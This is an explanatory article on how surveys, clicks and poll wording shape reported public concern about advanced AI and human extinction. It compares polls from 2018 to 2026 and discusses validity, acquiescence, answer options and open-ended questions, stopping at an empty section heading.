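# Measuring Public Concern about Advanced AI: Surveys, Clicks, Advertisements and Their Confounds

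## What surveys and clicks try to measure

Public concern about advanced AI is how much people worry about what powerful AI systems may do to them, their society or humanity. Superintelligence and persuasive AI attract particular attention. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and persuasive AI is AI that somebody uses to change what people believe or do, usually through conversation. Polling companies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups publish figures on how worried the public is, many of them from the United States and Britain.

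Nobody can observe worry directly, so pollsters infer it from survey answers and advertisers infer it from clicks. These inferences can be wrong even when the records are accurate. For example, a person may tick "very concerned" after months of worry, because the question itself has just raised a frightening idea, or because ticking the first box was the quickest way to finish, and the recorded answer is the same in each case. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes abstraction and reduction as inherent to surveys, which turn a person's outlook into a code from one to five.

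### Six meanings of concern

A headline about fear of AI may be based on a question about any of six things: whether people have heard of the issue (awareness), how much it troubles them (worry), how likely they think it is to happen (perceived probability), where they rank it against other issues (priority), what they want government to do (policy support), or what they would do themselves (willingness to act). Strictly speaking, only worry is concern, and the others may or may not accompany it.

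Consider an invented respondent, Ruth, a school librarian who reads the news every morning.

| Measure | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about AI that could outperform humans? | A great deal |
| Worry | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Not very concerned |
| Perceived probability | What is the chance that this happens by 2100? | 20% |
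| Priority | Which two issues matter most to your vote? | Health care and prices |
| Policy support | Should the law require safety tests for the most powerful AI? | Strongly in favour |
| Willingness to act | Would you write to your representative about it? | No |

Ruth's views are consistent. She thinks the danger is real but doesn't dwell on it because she sees nothing she can do about it. Safety tests would cost her nothing, while her prescriptions cost her a lot. A campaigner could honestly describe her as a voter who sees a one-in-five chance of extinction and wants regulation, and a sceptic could just as honestly describe her as a voter who is not very concerned and won't write a letter.

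American voters gave answers similar to hers in the early summer of 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the whole sample, or about nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, left AI off their list. The title overstates this result, because people can worry a good deal about an issue without ranking it in their top two. About a week later, 78% of the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred mandatory standards for AI to no regulation. Voters seem indifferent to AI when asked for their top issues, but they strongly support regulating it when asked about policy.

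The measures overlap. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They found a correlation of 0.69 between how good or bad people expected its effects to be and whether they supported developing it. Squaring that gives 0.48, so the two answers share about half their variation.

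A survey question meant to measure one judgment can also pick up another. Zhang and Dafoe asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage various problems. Respondents gave a lower rating to AI failures that kill a tenth of humanity or more than to AI systems that act against their users' values and might physically harm people. Zhang and Dafoe attribute the lower rating to respondents thinking the catastrophe was improbable. If so, the importance ratings partly measured how likely people thought each problem was.

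*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates thinking, feeling and acting. It warns that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it and does not translate directly into what they do. Across 189 studies, 88% of the survey questions dealt with what people know or believe, 7% with behaviour and 4% with emotional responses. Worry is a feeling, so it falls in the category researchers have asked about least.

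### The instruments

Most published figures come from closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers. Open questions let people answer in their own words, so they measure salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind without a prompt. Some questionnaires ask for a number, such as the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction. In a before-and-after test, people answer a question, read an article or watch a video, and then answer again. Researchers treat the change in answers as the effect of the message.

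Websites can also ask visitors to rate how worried they are or how convincing they found an argument. These ratings come only from people who happen to visit the site. Advertisements can be used without asking people any questions. A platform shows an advertisement about AI risk and counts the clicks, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by showings) serves as a proxy for interest or alarm.

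### Validity, reliability and confounds

A measure is valid when it tracks the thing it is supposed to track. It is reliable when repeating it gives the same result, provided the thing itself has not changed. A confound is something other than the target that also moves the result. A simple model shows how these fit together. Write each person's score as

x = c + b + e

where c is the person's actual concern, b is the push from confounds such as curiosity, politeness or the wording of the question, and e is random noise, such as a slip of the finger. Noise makes a measure less reliable, but it averages out: quadruple the sample and the typical error from noise halves. Confounds that push people in the same direction don't average out. A poll of twenty thousand people gives a very exact estimate of average c plus average b, and no sample size will separate the two.

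On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults that November, the figures were 18% and 25%. The similar totals, 46% and 43%, suggest that the question is fairly reliable. They do not show whether it measures concern accurately, because whatever inflated or depressed the answers in April was probably still doing so in November.

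If b stays constant, subtracting one poll from another removes it, so the trend can be accurate even if the level isn't. But b can also change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. The concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. These results are consistent with two explanations. Liberals may have become more frightened, or they may have learned that people on their side worry about AI, at a time when a Republican president was arguing against a slowdown.

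Researchers can check validity in ways such as asking respondents what they took a question to mean or testing whether answers predict what people later do. Such checks are rare in this field. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the concepts that broad AI polls are meant to measure have generally had little testing for validity or reliability. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 38 had no participant feedback at the design stage.

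### Stated and revealed attitudes

A stated attitude is what people report when asked, while a revealed attitude is what an observer infers from their conduct, such as a vote, a donation or a click. Conduct is often considered more reliable evidence because saying something takes little effort, and the gap between the two is well documented. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites the "privacy paradox", in which people report serious worries about their privacy online but do little to protect it.

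When people say they are concerned but don't act on it, Anthis and colleagues do not conclude that they don't really care. Many people vote for compulsory recycling although few recycled before it was compulsory, and dieters pay coaches to push them to do what they say they want. Such people would often rather have policy follow their attitudes than their behaviour.

Another reason people don't act on concern about AI is that an individual has few obvious things to do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said his main worry was the loss of jobs, including his own. He brought up the film *Terminator* and then said he had no way to control any of it. An instrument that counted only his actions might well record no concern.

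Clicks and votes are also ambiguous measures of concern. Clicking on an alarming headline takes little effort, and a bored reader may do it as readily as a frightened one. In November 2026, the side opposing data centres, the computing facilities that AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Those voters may have been thinking about superintelligence or about their electricity bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls the buildings "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

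### From one survey to many

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe at what was then Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Each respondent judged how likely five of 15 global risks were within ten years and how much damage each would do. Respondents rated harmful consequences of AI, along with synthetic biology, among the less likely and less damaging risks. Yet 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, and 12% expected high-level machine intelligence to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that either the average American did not regard AI as a substantial global risk, or people did worry but expected the harm to come more than ten years later.

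British figures also started low. When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. Between the last two surveys, ChatGPT came out, and in March 2023 leading academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Within days of the letter, YouGov asked Americans about human extinction. The result drew attention because nearly half were concerned about AI, although at least four other possible causes worried more people. In the survey by Anthis and colleagues that year, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

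Public concern about AI is difficult to compare over time because most surveys are snapshots, and Our World in Data describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare. But YouGov has repeatedly asked about AI causing the end of the human race, and found that the share of people concerned rose after March 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives answers to the same core questions from about 1,300 adults in late winter and again in summer 2026. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears began in 2014 but first included AI in 2026. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, AI harming the political process entered the list in third place, with 51.9% of respondents afraid of it, but the earlier lists cannot show how long people had held that fear.

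By autumn 2026, pollsters were publishing national polls within days of one another. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped.

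### The politics of 2026

Warnings from inside the industry did much to put the subject on the agenda. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), current and former Anthropic employees warned in September that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay in favour of slowing down. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which President Trump rejected, arguing that America should lead the race. Sanders also headlined a Washington forum with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. In the October poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

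Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, puts midterm spending by groups that favour AI regulation at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's supporters. In its account, the winning strategy was to turn an abstract fear of extinction into everyday grievances about jobs, children's safety online and data centres, a shift that matters when interpreting polls. The number of Democratic election advertisements mentioning data centres rose from none between 2020 and 2024 to 659 in this cycle.

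Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race, but estimates of how much AI mattered to voters differed widely. In an NBC poll cited by Walters (2026) in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported data centres as a major factor for over half. But Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal told a panel that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

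These figures can all be right, because voters can call any number of issues a major factor but must choose among them when ranking what drove their vote. The NBC figure also covers AI and data centres together. Cygnal's respondents did show concern about AI. Mills reports that when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

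## How wording and answer options change the result

Three American polls published between mid-September and late October 2026 reported that 63%, 73% and 33% of people fear that AI could end humanity. The pollsters asked about much the same outcome, but they offered different answers and added together different numbers of them for the headline figure. Their questions on slowing AI down differ in the same ways.

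### Three polls on human extinction

The 63% comes from a Politico poll run by Public First, a London research firm. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of the answers that make up that total. The 73% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked about concern. The lowest figure comes from a joint poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

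| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 2,064 adults, online, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, released 30 September | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% | 73% |
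| ABC News | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, as one of several risks | High risk 33% | 33% |

Politico's 63% combines three answers, including the 26% who called the risk moderate. Quinnipiac's 73% includes the 35% who were only somewhat concerned, while ABC News's 33% counts a single answer, "high risk". If we count only the stronger answers ("almost certain" and "significant" for Politico, "very concerned" for Quinnipiac), Politico's figure falls to 37% and Quinnipiac's to 38%. The range across the three polls then narrows from 40 percentage points to five.

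That agreement is partly luck, because Quinnipiac measured worry and the other two measured perceived risk, and a person can have one without the other. But the remaining 4-point gap between Politico and ABC News is only a little larger than sampling error could produce. Politico's margin was 2.2 points and ABC's was 2, so the margin on the difference is √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3 points. According to the methods note in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC asked only half the sample several of its questions, with a margin of 2.8 points. If the extinction question was one of them, the margin on the difference rises to about 3.6 points.

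Respondents also had to decide what the labels meant. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could call the risk small because extinction is unlikely, or significant because of what would be lost. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) took it to mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) took it to mean that people were almost certain AI could do so, which is a much weaker belief. If two journalists read the answer differently, some of the 2,064 respondents probably did too.

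Quinnipiac's wording is even milder, at least as the pollsters summarised it. A person can be somewhat concerned that a future system could potentially threaten survival while thinking this very unlikely.

The headlines changed the wording further. Politico itself summarized the result as 63% of Americans saying AI could destroy humanity one day, and Common Dreams repeated this. Strictly speaking, that description fits more than 63% of the sample, because people who see a very small risk also think AI could destroy humanity. Nobody asked respondents whether they were terrified, and Landymore's "terrified" probably fits far fewer of them.

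Whether the fear looks bipartisan or more common among Democrats also depends on which answers are counted. In Blaze Media's breakdown by 2024 vote, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters chose "almost certain". Adding those who chose "significant" raises the totals to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

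### Lists, order and timing

ABC's respondents judged extinction along with other possible consequences of AI, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater inequality. Many people have read about hacking and layoffs, so extinction may seem remote by comparison, which survey researchers call a contrast effect. A list can also raise the rating for extinction, if someone who has just ticked "high risk" four times ticks it a fifth time out of habit.

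Pollsters know about these problems. Fox News warns in the methods note to its AI poll that the wording and order of questions can influence results. When AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about nuclear weapons in February, it showed half its respondents the answers in reverse order. This splits the advantage of coming first evenly between the two ends of the scale, so the average is roughly right even though people still favour whichever answer they see first.

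The three extinction polls also differ in how they reached people. Public First surveyed people online. ABC used KnowledgePanel, a probability sample in which every adult has a known chance of being invited. Quinnipiac usually polls by telephone. For its July survey, live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Speaking to a stranger may make some people less willing to admit that they fear AI could cause human extinction, and others less willing to seem complacent.

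The news also changed between the polls. Public First began interviewing the day after newspapers reported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and within days of an Anthropic researcher's very public resignation. By the time ABC started, President Trump had met technology executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which may have reassured some people. Because the sample, method and date changed along with the question, we can't use these polls to determine how many points of the difference came from the wording.

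### "Don't know" and the people it removes

Polls from the same autumn differed on whether AI is good or bad, and they seem to differ mainly in how many people took a side. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were not sure or did not answer. ABC News found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided.

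A larger share of all respondents was negative about AI in the ABC poll than in the Reuters poll. Among respondents who took a side, the order reverses, with 78% negative in the Reuters poll and 58% in ABC's. Quinnipiac falls in between at 61%, since 53% of its respondents expected more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm and 13% gave no opinion. However, Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and ABC's respondents rated AI's effect on themselves (50% good, 49% bad) more favorably than its effect on society.

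People who say "don't know" may never have thought about the matter, or may have thought about it and feel torn. If a survey doesn't offer that option, both groups have to pick another answer, and their answers look the same as firm opinions. But offering it lets people who lean one way avoid the effort of working out which. Pollsters have no agreed practice on this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center lists "not sure" among its answers on AI, while CBS News (2026) published several yes-or-no items in May whose two answers add up to exactly 100%.

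Different rates of "don't know" answers can also distort international comparisons. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, compared with 88% of people in the European Union in the data that GovAI set beside theirs. But 12% of the Americans said they didn't know, compared with 5% of the Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both groups.

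### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Agreeing is polite and usually quicker than thinking of an objection, so people may agree with a statement about AI when they would also have agreed with its opposite. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed it would have valuable ones. Those shares total 121.2%, so at least 21% agreed with both.

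People can consistently expect a technology to do both unexpected harm and unexpected good. In CBS News' May poll, 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, 78% to give themselves more power, 71% to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make tasks easier. These answers are also consistent, and respondents may hold a sensible mixed view of the industry. But because majorities said yes to every motive, flattering or not, the question format may have led some of them to agree regardless of the motive.

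A pollster can test whether people are responding to a statement's content or would agree with either side by giving random halves of the sample opposite statements. Suppose 80% of one half agree that AI companies should slow down, while 40% of the other half agree that they should not. If everyone answered on the content, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%, apart from sampling error. Here they add up to 120%, which suggests that at least 20% of people would agree with either statement. A simpler remedy is to put both sides in the question, as Quinnipiac did by asking whether AI will do more harm than good or more good than harm.

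Acquiescence matters less in comparisons between items on the same list. If it raises the share answering "yes" to each item in the CBS poll by the same amount, the ten-point gap between replacing workers and making tasks easier remains. It matters most for a single statement that almost anyone could accept, such as the claim that AI needs careful management.

### Pause, stop, slow down

Questions about policy add another complication, because a pollster has to decide what the alternatives are.

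| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for what AI companies should do | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, everything else 23% |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
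| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI down be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13%, not sure or no answer 32% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | Safely 73%, stay ahead 23% |

Politico found 48% support for a pause and Quinnipiac found 30% support for a stop, although the policies were similar, since Quinnipiac's stop would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. But Quinnipiac also let respondents choose to slow down, and nearly half did. Politico offered only a pause, continued development and "don't know", so its 48% probably includes some people who would be content with slower progress. A CBS News poll on 16–18 September also found that Americans preferred slowing to stopping.

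Politico's answer options also included reasons. The reason given for pausing was that AI is already good enough, so no option fit well for someone who wants a pause because AI still makes too many mistakes. In Blaze Media's figures, 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters answered "don't know", compared with 22% of the whole sample, so people who had voted for neither must have given that answer more often. Leaving out the undecided raises support for a pause from 48% to 61%.

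AP-NORC asked people to judge how fast AI is moving now. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) combines its headline result with the finding that roughly eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control. Some of the 64% may want a law, but others may only be complaining about the pace, without favoring any remedy. Quinnipiac's two restrictive options together drew 77%, 13 points more than AP-NORC's "too fast". One possible reason is that people treat the set of answers as a hint about what is normal. At least half of Quinnipiac's options involved restraint, while only one of AP-NORC's three implied that AI should slow down.

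### Naming a price

When a question mentions no drawback to safety, respondents can support it without weighing it against other goals. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, people rated each government goal separately. About eight in ten called human control highly important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most wanted to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy, about half wanted to promote innovation, and slightly fewer wanted to compete with China. Respondents could rate every goal "extremely important", including goals that conflict.

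Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback. 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But 64% already think AI is moving too fast, and many of them would have regarded slower development as a second benefit. The Reuters/Ipsos question is a harder test, because most people would recognise falling behind other countries as a loss. Respondents still chose safety by 73% to 23%. That result is better evidence of public priorities than Quinnipiac's larger majority, although few people would want to reject wording as attractive as "safely and responsibly".

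Conjoint experiments make it harder for respondents to just choose the answer that sounds best. Researchers randomly combine several features into hypothetical policies and ask people to choose between pairs of them. Comparing how often people pick policies with and without a feature shows how much it matters when they must weigh it against others. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. Before choosing, respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in workplaces, policing or warfare, with the subjects in random order.

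People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The United States, Britain and Germany were among the countries where this preference was strongest. It was weakest in China, where the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). So people still preferred safety when they had other things to weigh. The 12 points aren't directly comparable with the 50-point lead for safety in the Reuters poll, which asked about nothing else, but someone who had seen only that poll might well expect safety to overwhelm every other consideration.

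### What people think "AI" is

The three extinction polls described AI differently. Politico asked about "advanced AI", Quinnipiac about "future AI systems", and ABC about "the growth of AI", which could cover anything from chatbots to data centres. Respondents to any of the polls could have been thinking of superintelligence or of something much more ordinary.

It is also unclear who people imagine doing the harm. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. Many of the 73% who worry about human survival may therefore be picturing a terrorist or a government using AI. But the 33% excludes people who fear both dangers and fear human misuse more. CBS News asked about each danger separately and found most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

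Some pollsters define AI for respondents. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described it as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", with creating text and images among the examples. In January 2023, Monmouth University's pollsters used a more dramatic description, "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of their respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans a similar question that April without that description, 48% expected more good than harm.

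A 39-point gap is too large to be sampling error, even with only 805 people in Monmouth's poll. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description made it easier to imagine something hostile. But Rethink Priorities also offered more levels of good and harm to choose from and asked its question three months later, so the description is only a plausible explanation.

People distinguish between kinds of AI when a survey specifies them. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence less than developing AI in general, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The two answers correlated at 0.61, so people who supported one tended to support the other.

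### Experiments that change only the words

In a split-ballot experiment, a pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. The groups differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. Zhang and Dafoe included several of these experiments in their 2018 survey, and GovAI published the detailed results.

One survey asked some people whether "AI" needs careful management, others about "robots" and others about "AI and robots". On a scale from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement), the average for "AI" was 1.49. The average for "robots" was 0.09 lower, with a standard error of 0.05, and for "AI and robots" 0.03 lower, with a standard error of 0.04. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The proportion of "don't know" answers also barely changed.

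Yet the words did change what people had in mind. Another experiment gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten applications used it. The term made a statistically significant difference for nine of the applications, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, but not for social robots. Respondents picked about one more application for "automation" than for "AI". Hurried or distracted respondents also left out obvious answers, such as industrial robots when the term was "robotics", so some of what looks like confusion about AI was inattention.

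Other changes had small effects. Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents whether AI would create or destroy jobs in ten, twenty or fifty years, and asked others without specifying a period. The largest shift from the version without a period was 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.08, and the four versions together did not differ significantly. About a quarter of respondents to each version said they didn't know. Respondents who were asked about American AI research rated it 0.08 points lower than a separate group rated Chinese AI research, a difference that is statistically significant but of little practical importance.

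Wording may matter more than these experiments suggest. Respondents agreed so strongly with the item on careful management that its average was already near the top of the scale, which left little room for any wording to raise it. Most of the experiments also only swapped one noun or date for another. They did not add a middle option, remove "don't know" or attach a cost, which are the ways the 2026 polls differ from one another. None of the experiments varied a question about extinction.

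### A replication from 2023

Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of 2,444 Americans comes closest to a deliberate test of an extinction poll. It reworked questions that YouGov had asked a few weeks earlier. YouGov had found 58–61% in favour of a pause on some AI development and 19–23% opposed across three versions of the question, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities was concerned about demand effects, in which respondents guess what the researcher hopes to hear, so it wrote that "some" leaders had signed and added the view of others who disagreed. It found 51% in favour, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

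Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral framing might explain the lower support. The opposing argument may not explain much of it, since a YouGov version that also included a short statement of opposition still got 60% in favour and 21% against. The sample and the answer options could also account for part of the difference. Even in the least favourable version, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

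Similar wording did not guarantee similar results. Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against. ChatGPT was new and the open letter had just appeared, so opinion may have changed. But the 15-point difference in support is larger than the largest gap between the two organisations' results on a pause, where the wording was deliberately changed.

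Time limits seem to have mattered more. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a deadline, 44% said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities gave deadlines, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Someone who thinks AI will probably replace humanity in a thousand years could honestly answer "likely" to YouGov and "not at all likely" to Rethink Priorities.

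Rethink Priorities also objected that people might answer YouGov's question about concern according to how probable extinction seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. It therefore asked respondents how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Of these respondents, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. In the same month, 46% of YouGov's respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Evidently, many people express concern when a pollster raises the subject but don't think about it much afterward.

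### Asking without mentioning AI

Surveys can test whether people think of AI unprompted by leaving it out of the question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of threats to human survival, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if any of their three answers mentions AI. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" on its own does not.

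The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The Observatory dates the latest survey only as "today", in a post written more than five years after the group began in 2021. The survey therefore dates from 2026, and the final rise took roughly two years.

Each figure is based on about 300 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At 24%, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300), or 2.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 5 points either way. To compare 24% with 15%, pool the two samples (19.5% overall) and divide the difference by its standard error:

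z = (0.24 − 0.15) / √(0.195 × 0.805 × 2/300) ≈ 2.8

If awareness had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one in 200 pairs of surveys. The change from 12% to 15% gives a z of 1.1, which sampling error could easily produce, but the overall rise from 7% to 24% gives 5.8, which sampling error can't explain. These calculations assume that each survey was a random draw from the same population, but volunteers on a paid website may have become more interested in AI than other Americans have.

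Readers of the Observatory's post raised two objections. People who have heard the case for AI risk may still think other disasters are more likely, and the Observatory would wrongly count them as unaware. A top-three ranking is also weak evidence of how likely a person thinks the event is, because one respondent might rank AI third with a probability of 30% and another with a probability of one in a million. The author agreed with both points but doubted that they made much difference. He argued that most people find human extinction almost absurd, so very few have three other serious extinction worries to rank above AI.

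British evidence suggests that the crowding-out is more serious than he allows. When Rethink Priorities put a similar open question to 1,452 people in Great Britain in the summer of 2024, nearly all of them filled in three causes. Of the respondents, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. People can write "asteroids" in an empty box without being seriously worried about them. AI's share therefore depends on what else comes to mind, and it can rise because people have stopped thinking about something else. For example, memories of Covid were fresher in December 2022 than in 2026, so fewer people may have listed pandemics in 2026, leaving more room for AI.

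Rethink Priorities found that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. They were also much less likely to name climate change, so they may have named AI instead.

The Observatory's post describes its method as rough. Some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously, and the author did not consider 24% very meaningful on its own. He was more confident that awareness is rising and that an appreciable minority of the public is concerned. The survey supports the claim about awareness much better than the claim about concern, because people can name a possible cause of extinction without worrying about it. One reader thought the campaign for awareness had nearly succeeded if a quarter of Americans now put AI among their top three possible causes of extinction, but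 the author thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

### Open answers and lists

In Rethink Priorities' British survey, 9% named AI. A language model sorted the answers into categories, with separate ones for AI and for technology in general, and the researchers checked its work by hand. About twice as many Britons, 17%, had picked robots or AI from YouGov's list in 2023. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in August 2025, 55% picked nuclear war.

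The British gap is more striking because YouGov's respondents mostly ticked about two causes, while Rethink Priorities' respondents mostly wrote three. Choosing fewer causes should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI, as happened with climate change, which 38% picked from the list and 58% wrote down unprompted.

Rethink Priorities offered two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, where it seems plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly, and seeing it on the list makes it respectable. There is a little evidence for the second explanation in the organisation's 2023 American survey. Respondents guessed on average that 18% of the public thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, but only 9% said so themselves. If people project their private views onto others, some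 respondents were hiding their own, but they may equally have been bad at guessing.

An open question about extinction still gives people a large hint by telling them to think about the end of humanity, which a question about the most important issues facing voters doesn't do. A quarter of Americans name AI when asked what might kill everyone. Only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues in Jain's poll, where it competed with prices and health care as well as asteroids and nuclear war.

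AI harming the political process ranked third in Chapman University's survey of American fears, which seems to contradict this. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and that both fears ranked above climate change and running short of money. The data are from spring 2026, around the time of Jain's poll. But Chapman ranks fears by how many people share each one, so respondents don't have to choose between worrying about AI and worrying about a sick relative. A mild fear shared by half the country can rank above an intense fear shared by a tenth.

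## Asking people for the probability of extinction

Two people can mean different things by a "significant" risk, but 5% is the same quantity for everyone, so asking for a percentage seems to avoid the ambiguity of verbal labels. Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) reports an experiment in which 1,202 participants distinguished low probabilities from high ones better when they read numbers than when they read words.

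Survey questions about extinction are harder to answer because respondents have to produce a number themselves. Ruth, the invented librarian, answered 20%. She first had to decide what counts as extinction, imagine how AI might cause it by 2100, and judge how plausible that was. Then she had to turn a feeling such as "it could happen, but it probably won't" into a percentage. This last step is the least reliable, because 20%, 5% and 0.5% all fit that feeling. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained and can correct themselves, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on human extinction. Ruth has little to guide her except the answer box, so its design can change her answer.

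### The AI Impacts survey

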